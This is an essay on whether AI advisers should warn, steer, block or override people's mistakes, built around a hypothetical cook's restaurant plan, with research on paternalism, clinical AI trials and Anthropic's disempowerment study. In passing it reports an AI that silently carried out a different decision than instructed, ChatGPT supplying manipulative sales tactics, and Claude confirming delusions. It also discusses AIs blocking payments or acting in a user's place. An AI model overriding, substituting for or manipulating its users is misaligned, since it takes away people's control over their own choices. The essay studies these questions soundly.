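# Should advanced AI prevent human mistakes? The value of learning through error

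## Mistakes, trials and the ways an AI can intervene

Advanced AI systems can increasingly predict how a person's choice will turn out, and can warn, steer or stop the person. Whether they should is a hard question, mainly because people and societies learn much of what they know by getting things wrong. Philosophers have long debated when a parent, a doctor or a state may interfere with a person's choice for that person's own good, which they call paternalism. Unlike any of these, an AI adviser can be present at almost every decision, at almost no cost.

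Suppose a cook is about to put her entire savings of $100,000 into a restaurant that will serve only fermented food, in a town that has never had that kind of restaurant. She gives an AI system her plan, the lease and her accounts. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the restaurant will close within three years and she will lose her savings.

The case is hypothetical, and its 80 percent forecast is pessimistic even for restaurants. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Luo and Stark, 2014) analyzed government records of 81,000 full-service restaurants in the western United States. Only 17 percent of the independent restaurants failed in their first year, far fewer than the nine in ten of popular belief. The median restaurant lasted about four and a half years, or 3.75 years if it opened with five or fewer employees. The AI would therefore need a reason specific to this plan for its forecast, and it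 would be mistaken if it merely repeated the nine-in-ten figure.

### Slips, mistakes and bad luck

James Reason, a cognitive psychologist who studied accidents, sorts errors by what the person intended. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he calls an error a slip or a lapse if the person's actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan was inadequate to the goal. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the American patient-safety report *To Err Is Human*, gives medical examples. A doctor who means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg has made a slip, while a doctor who chooses the wrong drug after a wrong diagnosis has made a mistake.

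The cook makes a slip if she types an extra zero into her first order of cabbages, and a mistake if she leases a site whose rent is more than its thirty seats could ever bring in. Hardly anyone objects to an AI that catches the extra zero, since the correction serves the plan she already has. Warning her about the rent is more delicate, because the AI has to tell her that her judgment is wrong.

Reason also separates mistakes made with a bad or misapplied rule (say, a stock-keeping habit from a previous job that fails for food that matures over months) from mistakes made in a novel situation, where the person is not sure what they are doing. He considers errors in novel situations inevitable. Although his field exists to prevent accidents, he denies that errors are intrinsically bad, because people need them to learn by trial and error.

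His definition of error leaves out failures due to chance. If the restaurant fails because the council digs up the street for a year, the cook may have made no error. Decision analysts insist on distinguishing a bad decision from a good decision that turned out badly, but most people find this hard to do consistently. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to perform a heart operation with an 8 percent risk of death, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician had the same information in both cases. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

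Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". Its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. The AI's forecast gives only the odds, so the AI cannot tell whether the cook is making a mistake without information about her goals. With an 80 percent chance of losing $100,000 and a 20 percent chance of success, she breaks even on average if success is worth $400,000 to her. If she can hope for a modest living at best, the bet is financially poor. If she would rather try and lose than never run her own kitchen, it may still be a good bet by her own standards.

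Grading the AI requires the same care. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of decisions by language models, points out that a score based only on outcomes also measures luck. If the cook ignores the warning and thrives, for example, the warning may still have been sound.

### When nobody knows the answer

An avoidable mistake here means a choice that conflicts with the person's own goals, when someone else or an AI already knows the better choice. A trial is an attempt whose result nobody knows beforehand, so a failed trial is not an avoidable mistake.

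Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard Business School, makes nearly the same distinction. *Strategies for Learning from Failure* (Edmondson, 2011) contrasts preventable failures in routine work with "intelligent" failures at the frontier, where nobody could have known the answer because the situation was new. Between them she places failures in complex systems, where many small things go wrong together. She calls "trial and error" a misnomer at the frontier, since "error" implies that a right outcome existed. Organizations constantly blur the distinction. The executives she interviews usually say that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of failures in their companies deserve blame, but admit that 70 to 90 percent are blamed.

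The restaurant involves both mistakes and a trial. The rent, the missing permit and the lack of any cash reserve are avoidable mistakes that a competent accountant would spot. Finding out whether this town will eat fermented food three nights a week is a trial. The AI's single figure of 80 percent combines the two. A useful adviser would separate them, because the cook can fix the rent and still run the trial.

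The cook could also run a smaller trial, such as a stall at the weekend market. In *Right Kind of Wrong*, Edmondson counts a failure as intelligent only if it happens in new territory, in pursuit of a goal, with good reason to think the attempt might work, and in an experiment small enough to avoid undue risk. The cook's larger trial meets most of these conditions but falls far short of the last. Edmondson's example is the design firm IDEO, which tested a new strategy service on one project with a mattress company, without announcing it publicly. The project failed, IDEO changed how it staffed the work, and by 2011 such services brought in more than a third of its revenue.

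The difference between an avoidable mistake and a trial matters to this debate because society loses more when an AI prevents a trial. If the AI stops an avoidable mistake, the knowledge already exists somewhere, and the cook loses what she would have learned for herself and some of her say over her own life. If it stops a trial, everyone else loses the answer too, and nobody can check the AI's forecast because the restaurant never opens.

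In practice, the boundary between mistakes and trials is a matter of degree. Suppose the AI's forecasts are well calibrated, so that of a hundred restaurant plans it gives an 80 percent chance of failure, about eighty fail. About twenty of those cooks would have succeeded, but the AI cannot identify them in advance, so its forecasts are much less informative about any one restaurant than about the group.

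Researchers describe the underlying tension as one between exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means taking the option that looks best on present evidence, while exploring means trying an uncertain option partly to find out how good it is, accepting that it will often turn out worse than the safe choice. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Someone who does not know how many of the cards are red learns something by drawing one, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary, and puts each card back, learns nothing, so exploring makes sense only with the unknown deck. They add that such learning is useful only across a sequence of similar decisions, and the cook has one stake and may get only one try. The next cook, the landlord and the town's other restaurants will make many more decisions, and they can use what her failure reveals without bearing the loss. The value of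 exploring depends heavily on how many choices remain, and mathematicians have worked out this relationship in some detail.

### What is at stake, and for whom

An error is irreversible if nobody can undo the damage. Losing $100,000 at 28, with a trade to go back to, is painful but mostly reversible. At 63 it may not be. The psychology of the decision can be the same in both cases. Reason gives the example of a person who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster and is mildly embarrassed, while an operator at Chernobyl who worked a control wrongly contributed to a catastrophe. He uses the term "free lessons" for unsafe acts that did no harm this time but could have in other circumstances. An AI has the least reason to prevent these errors, provided that somebody notices them.

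Harm to oneself also differs from harm to others. *Why Do Errors Happen?* repeats an aviation saying that the pilot is always first at the scene of the accident. In medicine, the patient suffers from an error and the professional rarely does. The cook's savings are her own, but her brother may have lent her money, four employees may have left steady jobs, and badly fermented food can poison a customer. An AI that holds her back to protect the diners is not being paternalistic. Public-health ethics also makes this distinction. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, wants public-health programs to reduce the risks that people impose on each other, as Hampshire County Council's *The Stewardship Model* records, but holds that they should not try to coerce adults into healthy lives.

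### The degrees of intervention

"Preventing" a mistake can mean anything from mentioning a statistic to emptying a bank account. The seven degrees of intervention below run roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Degree | What the AI does about the restaurant | What the cook must do to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives the 80 percent estimate, with its reasons and the record of similar restaurants | Nothing |
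| Question | Asks how she would live if the money went, and what she would count as success | Nothing, though she may want to answer |
| Warn | Advises her not to sign the lease | Disregard the advice |
| Set a default | Draws up the papers for a market stall unless she asks for the full restaurant | Ask |
| Delay | Holds her transfer to the landlord for a week | Wait |
| Block | Refuses to make the transfer | Find another way to pay |
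| Act in her place | Turns down the lease and moves her savings into a fund | Notice, and undo it if she still can |

The stronger interventions require an AI with access to her money or correspondence. A chatbot without that access can only inform, question and warn, although a persuasive enough warning may stop her as effectively as a block.

The scale follows one from public health, the "intervention ladder" for governments described in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*. The top rung is eliminating choice, as when a state isolates patients with an infectious disease, and the lowest is doing nothing or simply monitoring. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticizes the ladder for implying that people have the most autonomy when nobody intervenes, although some interventions increase it. This objection applies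 to the cook. Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgment, which is more than having options open, and she can do that better once she knows that the lease binds her for ten years.

Researchers have begun to measure where AI assistants stand on such a scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, has categories for replies that hand a decision back to the user, for instance by asking what matters most to them or by declining to choose for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) deducts eight points if an assistant makes an important decision for the user or pushes hard for one option, and four if it steers subtly through biased framing. One could argue that subtle steering should lose more points, since the cook can push back against open pressure but may never notice a slanted summary.

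Delay can be less intrusive than its place in the table suggests. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a form of it for professionals who make decisions with the help of an algorithm. A yellow flag marks uncertain predictions, but the professional still sees every prediction and makes the decision. The pause is meant only to prompt reflection.

At the far end, an AI can act in someone's place without any visible confrontation. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI told to carry out one decision wrote a letter that carried out a different one. The letter announced a suspension, and participants sent it even in cases where they said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The researchers asked about intent only after the letter had been sent, so they cannot tell whether people missed the swap or changed their minds. The cook would at least notice if an AI blocked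 her, but she might discover a substitution only when the landlord wrote back.

### What AI can do in late 2026, and how people use it

This would matter little if AI forecasts were poor. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professionals led AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a live contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead is far too small to rule out chance, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI entry.

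Those contests concern public events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) studied a case closer to the cook's in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They gave AI models and people the same short summaries of 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and had them predict which of two projects would raise more. The best model, from 2025, ordered 79 percent of the pairs correctly. The best of three trained investors got 67 percent right, and the pooled judgments of 346 managers got 56 percent, where guessing would get 50. The model's lead over the managers is solid, but its lead over the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063).

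A venture that raises money may still close, and ranking ventures is easier than estimating the odds for one of them. Csaszar and colleagues also report a deeper objection from strategy scholars, who hold that the odds for truly new ventures are unknown or unknowable, so past data cannot supply them. The tournament weakens the broadest version of this claim, because the projects were new and their outcomes were not yet known. It provides little evidence about the rare venture unlike any on record, which is how the cook would describe hers.

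People already take decisions of this kind to AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Google, is based on interviews in 2025 with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants consulted chatbots about investments, diets, diagnoses and whether to leave a partner, and errors did little to put them off: one business owner learned ten hours before a meeting with investors that the presentation she had relied on a chatbot to build had failed, but she kept using it because she felt it had made her more capable overall. Participants with little confidence in their own judgment tended to defer to the AI, and many worried about becoming dependent. The researchers deliberately recruited heavy users, so the findings are weak evidence about the public at large. Still, they suggest that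 a mistaken warning about the restaurant would carry weight with the cooks least able to dispute it.

### Four positions

Some think an AI that foresees an avoidable mistake should help prevent it. It could act as a "choice engine", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for an AI that steers people toward what they would choose if informed and unbiased. Others would let the cook make her own mistakes, because the life and savings are hers and because a person who never decides badly may never learn to decide. A third group wants to protect error mainly for everyone else's sake, because discovery needs attempts that look foolish beforehand. A fourth proposal, delegated exploration, would have AI systems run the trials in people's place, in simulation, laboratories or limited tests. The town might then find out whether it likes fermented food before anyone risks $100,000 on it.

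## The case for using AI to prevent mistakes

The case for prevention starts from the fact that many bad choices are bad by the chooser's own standards. The cook does not want a lease she cannot afford, so an AI that can see she is about to sign one does not help her by staying silent. Cass Sunstein has developed this argument furthest. He teaches law at Harvard, wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, and ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012.

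### How a choice engine works

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) begins with the mixed record of help that treats everyone alike. Its first example is calorie labels, which seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people who most need them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A label can therefore shift average behavior in the right direction and still leave people worse off overall, if it shames people who cannot change and restrains people who had no reason to change.

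A choice engine is meant to avoid this by learning about the person first. A laptop buyer might ask for a machine that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, and the engine returns a short list. Such an engine is little more than a search filter. It becomes paternalistic when it also corrects for errors the buyer is likely to make.

Sunstein cares most about errors that create "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves. One of his examples is a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 in fuel. A buyer may turn it down because she does not know how to convert miles per gallon into dollars. Or she may know how much she would save but give the later savings too little weight, a tendency that economists call present bias. One study he cites found that car buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16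 to 39 cents of the purchase price. But he also cites research in which buyers respond to gas prices quite sensibly, and he warns that present bias "has to be demonstrated, not simply asserted".

To correct an error, the engine needs a standard for the right choice. Sunstein's standard is what the particular buyer would choose if informed and unbiased. It keeps the buyer's tastes, so someone who loves large cars still gets a large car, but it removes any impatience that a reasonable discount rate cannot explain. Sunstein admits that this relies on a philosophical judgment. Neglecting her later self is a mistake if the buyer today and the buyer in ten years are the same person, but it may not be if they are more like two people.

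Most readers will probably accept that judgment, but it is harder to apply. The cook might put her savings into the restaurant because she underrates the risk, which is a bias, or because she cares more about the next three years than about a comfortable retirement, which may not be one. Her bank records would look the same in both cases.

Once the engine has estimated the right choice, it steers people toward it. It might rank cars as Good, Better and Best, or show a single one marked "Best For You" with the others a click away. An employer could enroll each worker in the retirement plan that best suits her age and income, and let her opt out. Sunstein is also open to asking "are you sure?" and requiring a few extra clicks before someone can choose a plan with high fees. But he wants people to keep a high degree of freedom to choose, because they want different things and the engine may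 have misjudged them.

Sunstein expects such misjudgments, because some choice engines will be crude and researchers have already found human-like biases in language models. Worse, the designers may not be trying to help. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it supplied ten techniques, with ethical caveats at the beginning and end. He therefore wants the law to police deception and manipulation by these engines.

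### What AI changes in Mill's argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may not coerce adults purely for their own good. One of his reasons was that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do. Outsiders rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong for a particular person. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related case for markets, arguing that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

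In a 2013 essay in The New York Review of Books, Sunstein answered part of Mill's argument by arguing that outsiders may well know the odds better than the person choosing, since people are unrealistically optimistic about themselves. In one study, over 80 percent of drivers thought they were safer and more skillful than the median driver. His answer to the worry about general presumptions was weaker. In *The Storrs Lectures* (Sunstein, 2013), he concedes that a single rule will harm some people because tastes and situations vary so much, and suggests that defaults tailored to each person's past choices might one day solve the problem.

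*Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) proposes using AI to help people avoid mistakes. An AI with a restaurant owner's accounts, her lease and ten years of her messages depends much less on assumptions about restaurant owners in general.

*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) then stresses the "epistemic foundations" of Mill's and Hayek's case for free choice, meaning their claims about who knows what. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay by Brendan McCord, spells out the implication that if people should choose for themselves because they know best, that reason for leaving them alone weakens when an AI comes to know better. Sunstein still insists on freedom of choice rather than letting the AI decide, now citing dignity as well as autonomy and the diversity of tastes. McCord replies that people develop judgment only by choosing, which is an argument for leaving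 them free to err.

Sunstein's argument is more convincing about practical facts than about what matters to a person. An AI may well know more than the cook about rents, permits and failure rates, but it is much less likely to know what running her own kitchen would mean to her. She may never have told anyone, and she may not know herself until she has tried it. So AI weakens Mill's claim mainly when the person already has a goal and needs a way to reach it.

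### Coercion where steering fails

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks Sunstein doesn't go far enough. If people err as predictably as he says, and many ignore nudges, she sees little reason to leave them free to err. Her book *Against Autonomy* (2013), which Sunstein reviewed in the same New York Review of Books essay, defends mandates and bans. She writes about governments, but much of her argument would also apply to an AI that could block a payment.

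Conly's paternalism applies only to the means people choose, and she would not let a government tell them what a good life is. Most people want to live long and stay healthy, but they sometimes choose badly how to get there. Coercion that corrects the means gives them what they wanted anyway. She sets four conditions for it. The activity being restricted must conflict with the person's long-term goals as the person sees them. The measure must work, and its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the frustration of people who lose a choice. It must also do better than the reasonable alternatives, so she prefers an educational campaign to a ban if the campaign would achieve as much with fewer drawbacks.

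She thinks New York's ban on trans fats passes this test and that a ban on cigarettes probably would too, although she knows it could create a black market. She is much less sure about stopping people from buying soda with food stamps, partly because people really enjoy soda.

Conly replies to those who find this insulting that "it is not disrespectful to accurately estimate someone's abilities" (quoted by Sunstein). She grants that autonomy is valuable, but "not valuable enough to offset what we lose" by letting people choose badly. She also thinks coercion can free people to focus on what they care about. For example, she wants a safe car but doesn't want to work out the safety standards herself.

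Sunstein agrees with more of this than one might expect. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he accepts compulsory seatbelts and social security, and says that defenders of nudges might support other mandates if the evidence is very strong. The Storrs Lectures report that cigarette taxes appear to make smokers happier, which is hard to explain if people always choose what is good for them.

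Sunstein's main reply to Conly is that whoever does the coercing can make mistakes. A ban covers everyone, including people it does not suit. Means and ends are also hard to tell apart in practice, since someone who keeps putting off a diet may lack willpower or may care more about good meals. Sunstein argues in his review that the freedom to refuse protects people when officials get it wrong.

An AI could stop one person's payment and let another's through, so its coercion could be more selective than a statute. But a single widely used system could repeat the same misjudgment with millions of people, and if they could not refuse, nobody would see how the forbidden choices turned out. For the cook, a block would probably fail Conly's own test anyway, because explaining the rent and suggesting a market stall might prevent most of the loss, and it is not clear that she values the $100,000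 more than the attempt.

### Guardian angels

Sunstein's engine mostly responds when someone consults it. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes software that would watch for trouble without being asked in *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note. This "guardian angel" would run on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and warn her when she is about to do something she could seriously regret.

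Suppose the cook is writing a furious email to her landlord at midnight. The system would analyze what she is typing, who will receive it, how the two have got on in the past and what is on her calendar. It would keep this data on her device where possible. One set of detectors would look for common risks, including legal, financial and reputational ones. Another would look for signs of a "hot state", such as fatigue or hurry, in which people tend to decide badly.

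The system's response would depend on how serious the problem looks. It might do nothing, show a faint visual cue that she can expand, ask a gentle question, or give an explicit warning with its analysis. Optionally, it could alert someone she trusts. It would also offer easy alternatives, such as a calmer draft or a delay until morning. Nothing in the sketch stops her from pressing send. Forethought calls related systems that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels".

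The design aims at "endorsement later, not momentary impulse". Later endorsement is easier to measure than what an idealized chooser would want, because a developer can ask people a week later whether they were glad of the advice. But outcome bias may distort their answers, since a cook who ignored the warning will tend to judge it by how the restaurant did. Forethought acknowledges that its design for content feeds has a similar problem, because people may struggle to judge afterwards what was useful to them.

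Forethought thinks no part of an AI "guardian angel" is obviously infeasible. The hard part is reliability, since people will switch off a guardian that is often wrong. Forethought suggests starting with narrow products, like a guard against heated emails or a check on expensive trades at finance firms.

A broader argument for using AI to prevent mistakes is that many harmful problems begin with unforced errors, which are decisions that look obviously bad in retrospect, such as signing a contract without reading the fine print. Decisions made during the transition to advanced AI could shape the long-term future, so an unforced error now may do far more harm than it would in ordinary times. People who are better informed and more in touch with their own values should make fewer of these errors.

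This is plausible, but it covers only part of the danger. If AI companies race because each expects the others to, a calmer and better-informed executive may still race. Forethought notes that people can make decisions that they fully endorse but that are bad for the world. In discussing a related tool for reflection, it also worries that the people who would gain most, including decision-makers in governments and AI labs, may be the least likely to use it.

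### Evidence from cars and clinics

Cars with automatic emergency braking already prevent some driver errors by detecting an obstacle ahead and braking if the driver has not reacted in time. This is about the easiest case for prevention, because the driver does not want to crash, there is no time to discuss it, and she would learn too little from the collision to justify the harm. The main worry is false alarms, since braking hard for no reason can itself cause a crash. Professional decisions are a harder case because the person often has information the machine lacks and needs to keep getting better at the job.

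Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI on decisions of this kind. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, and treat everything from infants' fevers to chronic disease. In 2024 Penda gave them a button to get feedback from a language model on the current visit. Clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

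*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the next version, AI Consult, automatically sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a key section of the record. A green light means no concerns. Yellow means there is advice she can choose to read, and red opens a warning she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change or keep her decision.

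From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, it ran without showing alerts, so that the researchers could see which ones it would have raised. The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was about one for every 14 visits.

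The result also depended on Penda's efforts to get clinicians to act on the alerts. At first, both groups left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, although only one group could see them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians, appointed advocates at each clinic and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

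There are reasons to be careful with these results. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When two physicians graded the same record, they agreed only somewhat better than chance on whether it contained an error. Because they graded written records, a tool that prompts fuller notes could improve the grades more than it improves the care. Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients felt eight days later. Among those who answered the phone, 3.8 percent in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group.

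Clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some errors before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the AI's first response to any section was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among these clinicians, and stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those without the tool. Korom and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at treatment decisions. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that preventing mistakes can also teach people to avoid them.

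The study is still weak evidence about lasting skill. The clinicians with the tool also received the coaching, so they could have learned from either. The AI set the standard, and some clinicians may have learned mainly how to write records that met it. The study lasted eleven weeks and did not test them with the tool switched off.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial that followed almost immediately. It randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This time the clinicians got no extra incentives to use the tool. Expert reviewers again preferred the work of those who had it, and the odds that they rated a treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group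 and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

So few treatments failed in either group that the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, and it could also have missed a rare but important one. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed a child's condition, which a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. One such case barely changes an average over thousands of patients, most of whom recover anyway.

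The trial also suggests why a red alert should be hard to miss but possible to overrule. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged about 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills, and they call for research on designs that would strengthen those skills.

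### Sunstein's answer on learning

Long before these trials, Sunstein raised the problem of learning as an objection to his own view. His Storrs Lectures list it among the main objections to paternalism, because people who choose badly about diets, love or investments can learn from it and become better choosers. "Life is a movie, not a snapshot", he writes. A worker whose employer enrolls her in a savings plan will probably learn less about saving than one who has to pick a plan herself. Sunstein accepts that even gentle paternalism can infantilize people in this way. One remedy he considers is to drop the default and ask everyone to choose.

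Sunstein's main reply is that the objection is too abstract. Whether people learn enough from a kind of mistake to justify the harm it does is a question of fact, and the answer will differ across kinds of decisions. Someone who orders a bad lunch can choose a better one the next day, but few people take out enough mortgages to become good at choosing them. Sunstein thinks it is dogmatic to rule out every response in advance when a bias causes serious harm. He adds that warnings and disclosure leave people free to experiment.

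He also argues that some influence is inevitable, because every form has a default and every cafeteria has to put something at eye level. This argument applies better to forms than to AI, because an assistant can keep quiet about the lease if the cook has not asked. Sunstein grants that governments can likewise choose not to issue warnings. But if the cook asks for a list of options, the assistant has to put something first.

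His most persuasive point is that delegating decisions saves time. People already leave the safety of tap water, airplanes and antibiotics to others, and if they had to decide all of it themselves, they would have less time for the choices they care about. *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (Sunstein, 2017) adds that an institution that makes people choose when they would rather not is also overriding them. On this view, the cook should decide which mistakes she wants to learn from, but she has to do so before she knows which skills she will need. She might gladly leave the bookkeeping to an AI and discover only in a bad year that she cannot read her own accounts.

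## The case for leaving people free to make mistakes

An AI that stops the cook from signing her lease might save her $100,000 and still wrong her. People who believe this give different reasons. Some think people develop judgment only by making their own choices. Others think she has a right to choose badly, whether or not it does her any good. Still others think good conduct is worth less when nobody could have acted otherwise. These arguments should be tested separately because they concern different things. An AI that blocked only murder, for example, would not affect the cook's judgment about leases.

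### Choosing as exercise

Sunstein concentrates on Mill's argument that adults should be left alone because they know their own circumstances best, an argument that AI may weaken. But in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill also argues that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these faculties, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who merely follows custom gets no practice in recognizing or wanting what is best. Mill accepts that others might guide such a person along a good path and keep him out of harm, but asks what that person would then be worth as a human being.

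A better forecast does not answer that question. But Mill's argument does not require the cook to make a mistake. She exercises her judgment when she weighs the AI's warning about the rent against what she knows of the town, perhaps more than she would have without it.

Mill allowed for warnings. Later in the book he says that anyone may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him go. An 80 percent chance of failure is not a certainty, so Mill would presumably let the AI warn the cook but not block her.

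In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Brendan McCord distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what you want, from autonomy, which he defines as deciding what to want by your own judgment. He thinks a choice engine, an AI that weighs options for people, can increase agency while eroding autonomy. A woman who asks one for a car and accepts its recommendation may well get a better car, but she has not weighed the trade-offs or struggled with not knowing what she wants. Doing this once hardly matters, but if she does it for every important choice over a decade, she may no longer have the judgment to know when to reject a recommendation, even though she still can.

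McCord also thinks her standards will gradually stop being her own, which he calls "constitutional drift". A choice engine has to decide which of her wishes are biases before it can correct them. It might treat expensive dinners with friends as a failure of self-control when she thinks they are what money is for. If she accepts the correction, the engine then learns her tastes from choices that already reflect its view of her. Eventually her wants and its recommendations match because each has shaped the other. This would feel to her like becoming more rational. The process is also hard to reverse, because the better the engine performs, the more sensible it is to defer to it and the less she practices choosing for herself.

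McCord compares this to the "tutelary power" that Alexis de Tocqueville feared at the end of *Democracy in America*. This power is mild and far-seeing, like a parent's, but it keeps people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. "It does not destroy, it prevents things from being born," Tocqueville wrote. McCord adds that people who are used to deferring to a good engine will be vulnerable to a manipulative one. He expects the damage to be unequal, since people with strong habits of deliberation will use these systems as tools while others hand over their judgment.

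Drift is a plausible mechanism, but McCord offers no direct evidence of it. The experiments he cites concern lost skill and overconfidence, not whether people's values come to match a system's model of them. People also absorb standards from parents, friends and advertisers, so the objection cannot rest on outside influence alone. The new element would be a single adviser that models a person, corrects her toward the model and then learns from the result. A developer could look for drift by asking new users what matters to them, asking again a year later, and comparing the changes with those in people who did not use the engine.

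McCord's argument also treats judgment too much as a single skill. A woman who lets a recommendation engine choose her car may spend the afternoon deciding whether her father should move in with her, which probably exercises more of the abilities Mill cared about. Mill's argument is most persuasive for choices that help people find out what they value. The cook's decision whether to open a restaurant is one of these, but most decisions about the terms of her lease are not.

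### If people would rather delegate

Suppose the cook understands all this and still wants an AI to make her financial decisions. Anyone who stopped her to preserve her judgment would be interfering for her own good. McCord's argument therefore works better as advice to her, or as a reason for companies to design their products differently, than as a reason to forbid delegation.

Mill thought the law should limit this freedom in one case, by refusing to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person gives up all his later freedom in a single act. Delegating to an AI is usually very different, since a cook who lets an AI keep her accounts can take them back. The two cases become a little more similar if she can no longer read the accounts. She may also agree to each small step without ever agreeing to the end result.

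*Who's in Charge?* takes a fairly permissive view of delegation. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, do not think deference is harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to accept someone else's authority. They also don't object to every lost skill, since someone with GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars and still run her life as she wants. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. By this definition, the cook could let an AI negotiate her lease without losing any power that matters, provided that the AI acts on her values and does not mislead her.

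The researchers looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic published these rates for severe cases in January 2026:

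| What the conversation might distort | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In a typical case of the third kind, a user repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and appeared to send Claude's answers word for word. Some answers specified how many hours to wait before replying.

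These users asked Claude what to do and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic emphasizes that Claude was not overriding them, and that the problem came from people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and "Claude obliging rather than redirecting".

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. Many who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

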